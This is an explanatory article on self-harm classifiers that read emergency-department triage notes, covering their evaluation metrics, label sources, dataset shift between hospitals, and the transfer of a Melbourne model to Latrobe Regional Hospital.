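# Clinical text models trained at one hospital: how well they transfer, and why clinicians stay in the decision

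## Clinical text classifiers and the measures used to judge them

A clinical text model is software that takes free-text clinical notes and returns a label, a score or a set of extracted facts. Much of what nurses, doctors and radiologists write in these notes never reaches the coded fields of a patient's record. Researchers have built models on this text to find patients with a given disease, to count events for public health and to alert staff to patients in danger. One common kind, the risk classifier, gives each note or patient a probability of some condition or event and flags those that score above a chosen threshold.

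Developers often build a risk classifier from the records of one hospital, the development hospital, and then offer it to others. Its accuracy usually changes when another hospital uses it. How much it changes, and whether that matters, depends on the measure used and on what the new hospital wants to use the score for.

Detecting self-harm in emergency department notes is a well-studied use of clinical text classifiers. Self-harm means intentional self-injury or self-poisoning, whatever the motive. When a patient arrives, a nurse writes a triage note, usually a few dozen words long. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (Chen, Rajaram and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.4 million such notes from three Australian hospitals, and between 1.1% and 1.7% of them described self-harm. This low rate affects how to interpret nearly all of the results.

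### From note to flag

An invented note reads, "BIBA. Superfical lacs L) wrist tonight, states self inflicted. Tearfull. PHx depresion. GCS 15." It means that an ambulance brought in a fully conscious patient with shallow cuts to the left wrist and a history of depression.

The first step is to clean the text. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (Rozova, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sequence, built for notes from a Melbourne hospital. The program puts the text in lower case, expands shorthand ("L)" becomes "left"), separates words that the nurse ran together, corrects known misspellings from a dictionary of 43,909 pairs, replaces drug slang and drops any item without a letter. After cleaning, the invented note reads "biba superficial lacs left wrist tonight states self inflicted tearful phx depression gcs".

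The next step converts the words to numbers. A standard method, TF-IDF, gives rare terms more weight by multiplying a term's count in the note by the logarithm of (all notes ÷ notes containing the term). If 40,000 of 100,000 notes contain "pain", each occurrence gets a weight of ln(2.5), or about 0.9. If 500 contain "inflicted", each occurrence gets a weight of ln(200), or about 5.3. A term can be a pair or triple of words, so that "self inflicted" counts as a unit.

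A classifier then turns these numbers into a probability. Logistic regression, the simplest kind, adds up the weighted features to get a total, z, and calculates the probability as 1/(1 + e^−z). Suppose z starts at −4.25, which gives a probability of 1.4%, and "self inflicted" adds 2.9, "lacs" 1.4 and "tearful" 0.8. Then z is 0.85 and the probability is 70%. Rozova and colleagues instead used gradient boosting, which also outputs a probability but builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

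In the last step, the classifier compares the probability with the threshold. Rozova and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.3225, the value that best balanced misses against false alarms in their development data. The invented note's probability is well above it. One of their real notes, which described a self-inflicted wrist laceration, scored 0.3215, so the classifier did not flag it.

A language model can replace some of these steps. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (Irany and Akwafuo, 2026) adapts GPT-2, an early generative model, to radiology reports. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through layers that adjust each one using the tokens before it. A small added component, the classification head, converts the result into scores. More than 94% of the original parameters stayed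 frozen during training, which reduces the computation needed.

Chen and colleagues prompted a language model to screen every triage note for self-harm, then to extract evidence from the suspicious ones about the act, injury, method, timing and intent. A logistic regression trained on labelled notes made the final decision. The language model's own yes-or-no classifications found 90–95% of the self-harm cases across the test sets, but only 39–50% of its flags were correct. Adding the classifier trained on labelled notes raised the share of correct flags to 71–85%, though the share of cases found fell to 80–85%.

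### Where the labels come from

A label is the answer that a classifier learns to reproduce, and the best labels come from people who read the notes. For the Melbourne work, trained researchers in suicide prevention labelled each note under written rules. For example, they marked a note as negative if it recorded only a history of self-harm. Their agreement on a sample had a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Labelling took up to 20 person-hours per 1,000 notes.

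Expert labels still contain errors. When Chen and colleagues reviewed the classifier's most confident false alarms, they found that some notes labeled negative described an overdose with stated suicidal intent. Only one author did this review, on a small selection of notes, so we cannot estimate from it how often labels are wrong, but some of the classifier's measured errors are probably the annotators' mistakes.

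Using diagnosis codes as labels takes little extra work because hospitals already record them, but the codes are poor for self-harm. Rozova and colleagues cite a review by Paleczny, Osagie and colleagues (2024), *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes*, as finding that codes captured an average of 35.5% of intentional self-injuries and that 63.8% of the codes were correct. In *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm*, by Edgcomb, Saha and colleagues (2026), experts reviewed 3,828 mental health emergency visits by children and adolescents. They found suicidal or self-injurious thoughts or behaviour in 1,760 visits, while 1,282 visits carried a suicide or self-injury diagnosis. A classifier trained on codes also learns the coders' omissions, and testing it against the same codes will not reveal them.

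The third source of labels is later events, such as a readmission or an entry in a death register. These labels are much harder for a model to predict.

### Detection and prediction

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting standard for medical prediction models, separates diagnostic models, which estimate whether a condition is present, from prognostic models, which estimate whether an outcome will occur. Finding self-harm in the invented note is detection, because the note contains the evidence. Estimating whether the same patient will harm themselves again within a year is prediction, and the note holds little that would settle it.

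Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies. Only 6–17% of the people the algorithms classed as high risk later had the predicted outcome. The researchers judge this too low for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and recommend a needs assessment for every patient treated for self-harm.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are less negative. They examined 167 models and found that only 8% had been tested on outside data, but they identified five that performed well in those tests. They also note that services with limited staff must rank patients somehow, and currently do so by subjective judgement. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Seyedsalehi and colleagues mostly consider whether a model ranks people correctly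 and gives them accurate probabilities, whereas Spittal and colleagues put more weight on how many flagged people have the event. When the event is rare, a model can do well on ranking and probabilities even though few of the people it flags have the event.

### The measures in one count

Suppose a hospital runs a detection model on 100,000 triage notes, of which 1.4% describe self-harm. That share is the prevalence.

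| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 1,106 | 294 | 1,400 |
| No self-harm | 294 | 98,306 | 98,600 |
| Total | 1,400 | 98,600 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 1,106 of 1,400, or 0.79. Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of flags that are true cases, also 1,106 of 1,400, or 0.79. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the model leaves unflagged, here 98,306 of 98,600, or 0.997. These figures are realistic, since Rozova and colleagues report a sensitivity and PPV of 0.79 and a specificity that rounds to 1.0 on held-out notes from the hospital where they developed their model.

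Even at a specificity of 99.7%, one flag in five is wrong because non-cases far outnumber cases. If specificity fell to 99% with sensitivity unchanged, false alarms would rise from 294 to 986 and PPV would fall to 53%. At 95%, still respectable in most of medicine, there would be 4,930 false alarms and PPV would be 18%. Specificity also doesn't measure whether a program finds any cases, since one that never flagged anyone would have a specificity of 100%.

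PPV also depends on prevalence, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Spittal and colleagues calculated PPV for a hypothetical algorithm whose flag multiplies the odds of the event by ten. Among patients discharged after self-harm, 16% repeat it within a year, and the PPV for repetition would be 66%. In the same group, 2% die by suicide, and the PPV for suicide would be 17%. For suicide in the general population, it would be 0.1%.

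Unlike the measures so far, AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Rozova and colleagues report 0.99. With the count above, a classifier with that AUROC can still produce many false alarms, because a true case has, on average, 986 non-cases ranked above it (1% of 98,600). Most true cases rank much higher than that, but a minority of badly ranked ones pull the average down.

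AUPRC is the area under the curve of PPV against sensitivity. *Deep Learning for Epidemiologists* (2022) explains it as an average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. It ranges from the prevalence (here 0.014), for a model no better than chance, to 1. AUPRC can differ between hospitals even when AUROC is the same. On test notes from two of their hospitals, Chen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.985 at both, but AUPRCs of 0.887 and 0.816. PPV at the threshold was 0.84 at one and 0.71 at the other.

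Many researchers conclude that AUPRC is the better measure for rare conditions. Statisticians dispute this. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading": it measures ranking, and does so correctly. They object that AUPRC ignores correctly unflagged patients and shifts with prevalence, and they advise against substituting it. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derive the exact difference. Write FPR(t) for the share of non-cases scoring above t, and average over the scores t of the true cases:

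AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (share of non-cases) × average of [FPR(t) ÷ share of all notes scoring above t]

Because of the division in the second line, a false alarm near the top of the ranking lowers AUPRC much more than one further down. AUROC weights all ranking mistakes equally. The right weighting depends on the use. McDermott and colleagues show that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups of patients in which the condition is more common.

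The objection is sound, particularly for comparisons between hospitals, where a difference in AUPRC may reflect only a difference in prevalence. But it does not make AUROC a good guide to workload, and Van Calster and colleagues agree that AUROC omits some relevant information. A hospital needs the counts at the threshold to know what workload its staff will face.

A classifier also needs calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among notes scored 0.30, about 30% should be true cases. Ranking measures such as AUROC and AUPRC don't measure calibration. Dividing every probability by 100 changes neither of them, but it lowers the invented note's score from 0.70 to 0.007, and a threshold of 0.32 then flags no notes.

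### Internal, temporal and external validation

All these figures describe a model's performance on a particular set of records, so it matters where the records came from. Internal validation uses held-out records from the same hospital and period as the training records. The same nurses wrote both sets, on the same software, about the same local population, so the test can detect whether a model has memorised its training notes, but it can detect little else. Temporal validation uses later records from the same hospital, and external validation uses records from a hospital that was not involved in building the model.

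Papers use validation terms differently. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, count a later period at the same hospital as a form of external validation, while *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* ranks it as a weak test. A model described as externally validated may therefore not have been tested at a second hospital. Both Melbourne papers use "prospective" for later records that already existed when the researchers ran the model, with no live patients involved. According to *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a test is generally stronger the more the new patients differ from the original ones.

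### Three uses of one score

The modest-looking model in the table is excellent for counting how many people came in after self-harm. It flags 1,400 notes, and the true number is 1,400. It is wrong about 588 notes, but the misses and false alarms cancel. Rozova and colleagues point out that, for counting, PPV and sensitivity need only balance. The count becomes wrong if that balance changes. If sensitivity fell to 0.70 while PPV held, the model would flag about 1,240 notes, and a health department using it would see an 11% fall in self-harm even though the true number had not changed.

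Supporting a clinician is a different task because each note matters. The Royal Melbourne Hospital, the development hospital in both Melbourne papers, receives 260–300 emergency patients a day, so 100,000 notes cover about a year. Staff there would get roughly four flags a day, with a false alarm on most days and a missed case about as often. A false alarm takes a few minutes to read. A patient whose case is missed still gets ordinary care, provided that staff assess unflagged patients as carefully as before. This is a reason for a lower threshold. In the system of Rozova and colleagues, fewer than 3% of notes scored above 0.1, so a person could review all of those.

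Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should be set by weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm. Acting at a probability of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true case, while acting at 32% means accepting about two. Their preferred summary measure, net benefit, is the number of true positives minus the number of false alarms weighted by t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. For the table at 0.32, net benefit is 1,106 − 0.47 × 294, or about 968 per 100,000 notes, out of a maximum of 1,400.

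In autonomous triage, the score sets a patient's priority or pathway and no clinician reviews it. The 294 missed patients then wait as if they had not harmed themselves, and the 294 false alarms move ahead of other people in the queue. Although the two kinds of error are equal in number, a false alarm for one patient does not help another who was missed. Rozova and colleagues regard near-perfect performance as essential for any clinical application, and by that standard their system is suitable only for counting cases.

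### Why one hospital

The obstacles to training on several hospitals' notes, which would seem the obvious precaution, are mostly practical. Free text can contain identifying details that are hard to remove, and each hospital controls access to its own records, often in its own software. Irany and Akwafuo list privacy constraints and scarce labels among the field's persistent difficulties. Labeling may be the biggest obstacle. At 20 person-hours per 1,000 notes, labeling 100,000 notes takes 2,000 hours, more than a working year for one trained annotator, and yields only about 1,400 examples of self-harm. Adding a second hospital means repeating most of that work, and regional hospitals may have nobody qualified to do it.

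## Why a model's accuracy depends on the hospital

When a risk classifier moves to another hospital, its weights and threshold stay the same, but the notes change. This is an example of dataset shift, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later used on. Researchers often acknowledge this risk. In *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care*, a review of 226 studies, the limitation researchers reported most often was having notes from only one institution (39 studies).

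Let x be the text of a note and y its label, 1 for self-harm and 0 for anything else. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability, at a particular hospital, of each combination of text and label. It factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y)

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

In the first line, p(y) is the prevalence and p(x|y) describes how staff write about cases and non-cases. In the second, p(x) is the distribution of texts, regardless of label, and p(y|x) is the probability that a note with a given text is a true case, which a classifier tries to estimate.

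*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard names for changes in these factors. In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same, and anti-causal features shift is the reverse. In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same, and concept shift is the reverse.

For a fixed model, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC depend only on p(x|y), because they are calculated from how scores are spread among cases and among non-cases, not from how many there are of each. PPV and calibration also depend on prevalence. So if a model's AUROC falls at a new hospital by more than chance would explain, a change in prevalence alone cannot be the reason.

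### Different patients

Suppose the self-harm model, which has a sensitivity of 0.79 and a specificity of 0.997, moves from a hospital where 1.4% of notes describe self-harm to one where 0.5% do. Suppose also that nurses at both hospitals write about self-harm in the same way, so the only difference is how common self-harm notes are. This is called label shift.

Write Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and π for prevalence. Among N notes there are πN true cases, and the model flags Se × πN of them. There are (1 − π)N non-cases, and it wrongly flags (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)N of those. In the ratio of correct flags to all flags, N cancels:

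PPV = (Se × π) ÷ [Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)]

At a prevalence of 1.4%, this gives 0.01106 ÷ (0.01106 + 0.00296), or 0.79. At 0.5%, it gives 0.00395 ÷ (0.00395 + 0.00299), or 0.57. The table shows the counts per 100,000 notes and adds a hospital with twice the original prevalence.

| Prevalence | True cases | Correct flags | False alarms | All flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 395 | 299 | 694 | 57% |
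| 1.4% | 1,400 | 1,106 | 296 | 1,402 | 79% |
| 2.8% | 2,800 | 2,212 | 292 | 2,504 | 88% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all patients are non-cases at any of these rates. The number of correct flags rises and falls with the number of cases. At the 0.5% hospital, more than two flags in five would be wrong. Staff there might reasonably conclude that the model had got worse, although it ranks notes exactly as well as before.

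Differences in prevalence also make the model's case counts inaccurate. At the original hospital the misses and false alarms cancel out, but at a prevalence of 0.5% the model flags 694 notes when there are 500 cases, an overcount of 39%. Counts can also become inaccurate within one hospital over time. If self-harm at the original hospital doubled from 1.4% to 2.8%, the number of flags would rise by only 79%.

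Prevalence rarely changes alone. If one hospital's self-harm patients mostly arrive with cuts and another's with overdoses, p(x|y) changes as well, and a model trained mainly on cuts will miss more of the overdoses. Non-cases can also differ between hospitals. A hospital with a large psychiatric service may see many distressed patients who have a history of self-harm but no current injury. Their notes share many words with those of true cases, so the model's specificity falls, which lowers its PPV.

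Age is a harder problem, because it can change what a phrase implies. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* points out that notes at a children's hospital describe different symptoms, procedures and drugs from those at a general hospital. If the model sees more notes about croup, that is covariate shift, and the main risk is that it was trained on too few of them. But the phrase "ingested paracetamol tabs, amount unknown" (an invented example) suggests self-harm in a 15-year-old and an accident in a two-year-old. If the patient's age is in a separate field and the model reads only the text, the two notes are identical and p(y|x) depends on how many toddlers the hospital treats.

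Comparing a disease's overall prevalence at two hospitals may not reveal such differences. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes populations that have the same overall rate of a disease but different rates among people with particular features.

### Different writing

A blood sodium of 130 means much the same at any hospital, but a phrase in a note may not, because staff choose their own words, templates insert text that nobody typed, and the record software can alter the layout. The same condition therefore produces different text at different hospitals, which changes p(x|y), the probability of text x given condition y.

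Ferraro, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of natural language processing on cross-institutional portability*, compared emergency notes about influenza from hospital groups in Utah and Pittsburgh. They looked at 70 clinical findings, such as fever and cough, and the two groups used significantly different wording for 49 of them. To describe laboured breathing, for example, one clinician might write that a patient "was using his accessory muscles for respiration", while another might describe the skin drawing in around the ribs.

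Two teams, each working only with its own group's notes, then wrote rules for extracting the findings. The Utah program looked for section headings first and could handle about 150 variants. It recognised none of the 15 types of heading in the Pittsburgh notes, so it skipped large stretches of relevant text. It found 71% of the findings in Utah's notes but only 53% in Pittsburgh's. The findings it did extract in Pittsburgh were correct as often as the local program's.

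The Pittsburgh program transferred much better than Utah's. It read every part of a note and mostly searched for simple terms, without requiring particular words around them. It identified 73% of the findings in Pittsburgh notes and 67% in Utah notes. A separate model then used the extracted findings to distinguish influenza from everything else. Its AUROC on Utah patients was about 0.93 with either program, but on Pittsburgh patients it was 0.95 with the Pittsburgh program and 0.84 with Utah's. The Utah team had put more local knowledge into its rules, which made its program less accurate in Pittsburgh.

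Abbreviations cause another kind of error. Carrell (2017), in *Adapting clinical NLP methods for multi-site medical products research*, wanted to find drug side effects, which clinicians often shorten to "SE". In 33 of 50 sampled notes containing "SE", it meant the south-east quadrant of the city in a street address. A classifier trained on those notes would give "SE" little weight and so undervalue it at a hospital in a city without quadrants.

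Software can also change the meaning of a note after the clinician has finished it. In another of Carrell's examples, a progress note had "COPD oxygen and steroid dependent" on one line and "on oxycontin and oxycodone for dyspnea and pain" on the next. The database copy had lost the line break, so it contained the words "dependent on oxycontin", and a program searching for opioid addiction counted the patient as a case. A model trained on text with line breaks can fail this way at a hospital that exports its notes without them, even if clinicians at both hospitals write identically.

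Buying the same record system does not remove the problem. Carrell, Schoen and colleagues (2017) adapted an existing program for measuring the quality of colonoscopies to four settings in different regions. They succeeded, but it took considerably more time and effort than they had expected. According to a talk by Carrell, the work took more than two years, although three of the four sites used Epic software. *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* warns that local note templates may still differ even if every site adopts the same document names and data format. These templates can differ greatly. *Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions* examined how staff record whether patients can wash, dress and feed themselves. Two institutions relied heavily on standard assessment scales,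 but a third did not use them in these notes at all, so a program that searches for the name of a scale would find nothing there.

Models have particular trouble recognizing local names from other hospitals. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Stanford notes to find identifying details so that a hospital can remove them. It found 90% of doctors' names in Stanford notes and 85% in an older public collection from elsewhere. For hospital names, the figure fell from 79% to 39%. Doctors' names are probably easier to find because they often come with a title or signature, whereas staff may refer to a hospital by an abbreviation that only local people know.

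A self-harm classifier has the same difficulty with the names of wards and crisis teams. In a TF-IDF model, a word that never appeared in the training notes adds nothing to the score. A language model can split an unfamiliar name into pieces and use the words around it, but its training data contain no direct evidence of what that team does.

Different wording does not always reduce accuracy severely. *Clinical documentation variations and NLP system portability* (Sohn, Wang and colleagues, 2017) took a Mayo Clinic program that identifies children with asthma and tested it at Sanford Children's Hospital, with 298 children from each hospital. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two hospitals' notes scored 0.669 for similarity in their words but 0.971 in their asthma-related concepts. The program's F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, which is high only if both are high,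 fell from 0.937 at Mayo to 0.813 at Sanford, then recovered to 0.908 after local adjustments. Clinicians at both hospitals recorded the same facts about asthma, so most of the program's logic still applied after it was adjusted for differences in wording and in the types of note that held the information.

### Different labels

Two hospitals could have identical notes, but one might count only acts of self-harm while the other also counts stated plans to self-harm. The mix of texts, p(x), would be the same, but the probability of a label given the text, p(y|x), would differ for every note that records a plan without an act. A model that is perfect under the narrower definition would miss all of those notes under the broader one, and better text cleaning would not help.

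Definitions in real studies differ by about this much. The annotators of the Melbourne notes looked for self-harm itself, whereas Edgcomb and colleagues, working with children's emergency visits, included suicidal thoughts. Such differences can have a large effect on measured results. Posada and colleagues' model found 78% of the ages in Stanford notes and almost none in the public collection, which they attribute to the two collections defining the age label differently.

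Definitions of diseases also change over time. Butler and colleagues give the example of sepsis, which doctors once defined by signs of inflammation and now define by organ dysfunction. They also note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. A model trained on those records would have learned to label COVID-19 cases as one of those conditions.

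Hospitals that use the same written definition can still label similar patients differently. Ferraro and colleagues applied one rule to both hospital groups. A positive laboratory test meant influenza, a negative test meant another influenza-like illness, and no test meant "other". In the training data for their case-detection models, 38% of the Utah visits had a test result, compared with 10% of the Pittsburgh visits. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in illness or in how the researchers sampled visits. But two patients with the same cough and fever would get different labels if only one was tested, and the decision to test depends partly on local habit.

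### Different care

The influenza labels depended on clinicians' choices, and the text of a note often does too. A model can learn to use signs of those choices, which researchers call shortcuts, instead of signs of the patient's condition. Shortcuts work at the development hospital because staff there act consistently.

*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) reports shortcuts in a model that predicts whether a patient will go home the day after spine surgery. The study used 1,956 cases from one medical centre, with notes written too close to discharge already removed. Words such as "discharge" and "dc" still ranked among the strongest predictors according to SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a score. Notes from the day of surgery frequently contained phrases like "anticipate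 discharge tomorrow" and "likely home POD1" (the first day after the operation), so the model was partly repeating the surgical team's plan.

The researchers masked the most influential of these words in the training notes and retrained the model. Its probabilities became better calibrated, but it found fewer of the next-day discharges. Its AUROC did not consistently improve and sometimes fell slightly. The study covered only one hospital, so we can't tell from it whether the masked model would transfer better.

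It is also debatable whether to mask these words. The surgeon's plan is good evidence about who will leave tomorrow, and Cho and colleagues accept that some of the masked language was legitimate planning. A bed manager may be happy with a model that collects such plans. But it depends on surgeons writing their plans in the notes, which surgeons elsewhere may not do, and it adds little for a surgeon who wants to know whether a patient is ready to leave.

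An invented example shows how a shortcut fails in self-harm detection. Suppose nurses at hospital A write "MH team aware" in 60% of self-harm notes and 0.5% of other notes. The phrase multiplies the odds of self-harm by 60 ÷ 0.5, or 120. In a simple model that treats words as independent evidence, its weight is ln(120), or 4.8. If 1.4% of notes are self-harm notes, a note with this phrase and no other evidence gets a 63% probability of self-harm.

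At hospital B, nurses also notify the mental health team about panic attacks and psychosis, so the phrase appears in 4% of the other notes. The phrase should therefore multiply the odds by only 15, for a probability of 18%, but the model still gives 63%. With a threshold of 0.32, the phrase alone triggers a flag. In 100,000 notes, it would cause about 3,900 false alarms at B, compared with about 490 at A. The hospitals differ only in their rule for calling the team; the patients who harm themselves and the way nurses describe them are the same.

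What a note leaves out also depends on local practice. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term "clinical presence shift" for changes in what staff record and when they record it. If one hospital's triage form requires the nurse to ask about suicidal intent, a note there that doesn't mention intent probably means that the patient denied it. At a hospital without that requirement, the same omission may mean only that the nurse was busy. Even if the two hospitals' patients were identical, the recorded text and its relation to the label would differ.

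When a model predicts later events, the care a hospital provides can change the outcome. If a hospital phones every self-harm patient within a week of discharge and this prevents some repeat episodes, the probability of a repeat episode given the same note, p(y|x), is lower there than at a hospital that doesn't call. A model trained at a hospital without the calls will therefore overestimate the risk at one that makes them.

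Structured data can contain shortcuts, just as free text can. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which deals with a severe lung condition, reports that structured clinical variables can act as shortcuts when they stand in for the label. Information from doctors' notes was often less tied to how the labels were made. Switching from notes to coded fields therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will transfer.

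Butler and colleagues say that several of these changes occur together more often than not in healthcare. They describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the input data look different and reweight the training records to resemble the new patients, a standard remedy for covariate shift. This barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. The model needed a correction for the equipment instead. The lost line break in Carrell's example is a similar problem in text. Reweighting would do little, but restoring the line breaks would fix it.

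### Whether similar text predicts accuracy

A new hospital usually has plenty of notes but few or no labels, so it would be useful if the hospital could predict how well a model will work by measuring how similar its notes are to the training notes.

Khambete, Su and colleagues tested this idea inside a single hospital in *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance* (2020). They took 2,955 sentences from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each sentence mentioned a disease from oncology, cardiology or pulmonology (lung medicine). A language model had to decide whether the patient had the disease, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe". The researchers built seven training sets from one, two or three specialties and tested each trained model on seven test sets,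 which gave 49 results.

Models trained on one specialty had a mean AUROC of 0.92 on new sentences from that specialty, 0.87 when the test set mixed it with others, and 0.83 on specialties absent from their training data. So accuracy can fall noticeably even within one hospital. Some of the drop probably comes from the change in note type rather than specialty. About two thirds of the oncology sentences came from discharge summaries, and the oncology-only test set contained only discharge summaries, while most of the heart and lung sentences came from nursing notes and radiology reports.

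To measure similarity, Khambete and colleagues turned every sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They then calculated the cosine distance between each training sentence and each test sentence, which is zero when the two vectors point the same way, and took the median as the distance between the two sets. Greater distance was associated with lower accuracy, but it explained only 35% of the variation in AUROC for "yes" sentences, 30% for "no" and almost none for "maybe". Even these percentages may be too high, because the 49 results reuse the same sentences many times and so are not independent.

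A hospital could not rely on distance to predict a model's accuracy, because models with nearly the same distance can perform very differently. The model trained on lung sentences and tested on cancer sentences had a distance of 0.241 and an AUROC of 0.68 for "no". The model trained on heart sentences and tested on lung sentences had a distance of 0.242 and an AUROC of 0.96. The cancer test set had few "no" sentences, so the 0.68 is imprecise, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance alone.

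Accuracy also depends on the direction of transfer. A model trained on cancer sentences and tested on lung sentences had an AUROC of 0.91 for "no", compared with 0.68 in the reverse direction. The distance was 0.242 both ways, because the distance between two sets of text is essentially the same in either direction. Similarly, Ferraro and colleagues found that the Pittsburgh program did well in Utah, but the Utah program did poorly in Pittsburgh.

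One possible improvement is to compare only the words that matter for the task. In *A Cross-institutional Evaluation on Breast Cancer Phenotyping NLP Algorithms*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models at the University of Minnesota to extract facts about breast cancer and tested them on notes from the Mayo Clinic. The overall similarity of the two sets of notes was 0.54, but it averaged 0.91 for the terms the models had to extract. The researchers conclude that models tend to transfer better when the target terms are more similar, and the extremes of their results fit that. Terms for the type of hormone receptor had a similarity of 0.99, and the older kinds of model scored an F1 of at least 0.92 on them without retraining. Terms for the site of the tumour had a similarity of 0.74, and the same models scored below 0.27.

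Cancer stage is an exception. Its terms were the most alike of all, at 0.997, yet the Minnesota models scored between 0.58 and 0.77 on it. After further training on Mayo notes, they scored between 0.84 and 0.89, so the task was learnable. They had presumably lacked experience of how Mayo's clinicians present the stage in a sentence or a report.

High similarity therefore can't guarantee accuracy. Similarity compares p(x) between hospitals, but accuracy also depends on p(y|x), and unlabelled text contains no direct information about that. The two imaginary hospitals with identical notes and different definitions of self-harm would have a perfect similarity score, but the model would still fail at one of them. Averaging over all words makes similarity even less reliable as a guide to accuracy, because a few words can decide a label. For example, "states self inflicted" and "denies self inflicted"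 differ by one word but have opposite meanings.

Low similarity between two hospitals' notes is only weak evidence that a model will perform poorly at the new hospital, because much of the difference may lie in headings and standard phrases that the model ignores, as the asthma program's partial success at Sanford suggests. Comparing text is still worthwhile as a first check, since it takes little effort and can reveal an unfamiliar template or a missing section before anyone relies on the model. To measure the model's accuracy, someone at the new hospital has to read and label a sample of that hospital's notes.

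## A self-harm classifier moved from a city hospital to a regional one

To test the Melbourne self-harm classifier elsewhere, annotators read and labelled ten years' worth of triage notes, 316,877 in all, from Latrobe Regional Hospital, which serves a mostly rural area about 150 km from Melbourne. Rozova and colleagues then ran the unchanged classifier on all of these notes.

*Development of a Self-Harm Monitoring System for Victoria* (Robinson, Witt and colleagues, 2020) describes a project that monitors self-harm at eight emergency departments in the state of Victoria, six in Melbourne and two in regional areas. The researchers planned to follow trends, spot local clusters early and find out whether the number of self-harm patients changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. They needed a classifier that would work at several hospitals with different record software, but its training notes came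 from only one of the eight, the Royal Melbourne Hospital.

### The classifier and the two hospitals

After cleaning each note as described earlier, the system keeps the 2% of single words, pairs and triples most strongly associated with the label. Three gradient boosting models each produce a calibrated probability, and the system averages the three. Together, the models use 1,931 different terms.

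Cleaning the notes raised the best model's AUPRC from 0.81 to 0.85 in cross-validation (training on four fifths of the notes and testing on the rest, repeated for each fifth). Using five times as many terms raised it only to 0.86.

Rozova and colleagues set the threshold at 0.32 using Melbourne notes from 2012–2017 and kept it there for every later test. A hospital that installed the system without adjusting it would also be using a threshold based on those notes.

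Royal Melbourne serves about 550,000 people across 137 square kilometres, and its emergency department has a mental health team day and night. Latrobe serves about 300,000 people across 42,000 square kilometres and has no such team. Triage notes average 277 characters at Latrobe and 130 at Royal Melbourne. The patients' ages and sexes are similar, and self-harm is slightly more common at Latrobe (1.7% of notes, compared with 1.4%). The annotators used the same definitions for both sets of notes.

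The researchers left out children under nine because their intent is hard to judge. This removed only 193 visits in Melbourne, where most children go to a nearby children's hospital, but 45,120 at Latrobe, or one visit in eight. The results therefore don't apply to children under nine.

### Accuracy at Latrobe

| | Melbourne, 2012–2017 (held-out notes) | Melbourne, 2018–2021 | Latrobe, 2012–2021 |
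|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 79,823 | 329,655 | 316,877 |
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| PPV | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Sensitivity | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Specificity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The classifier's performance fell only slightly over four more years in Melbourne. It fell more at Latrobe, and chance is unlikely to explain that drop, since the 95% confidence intervals for AUPRC (0.82–0.86 on the held-out Melbourne notes and 0.77–0.79 at Latrobe) do not overlap.

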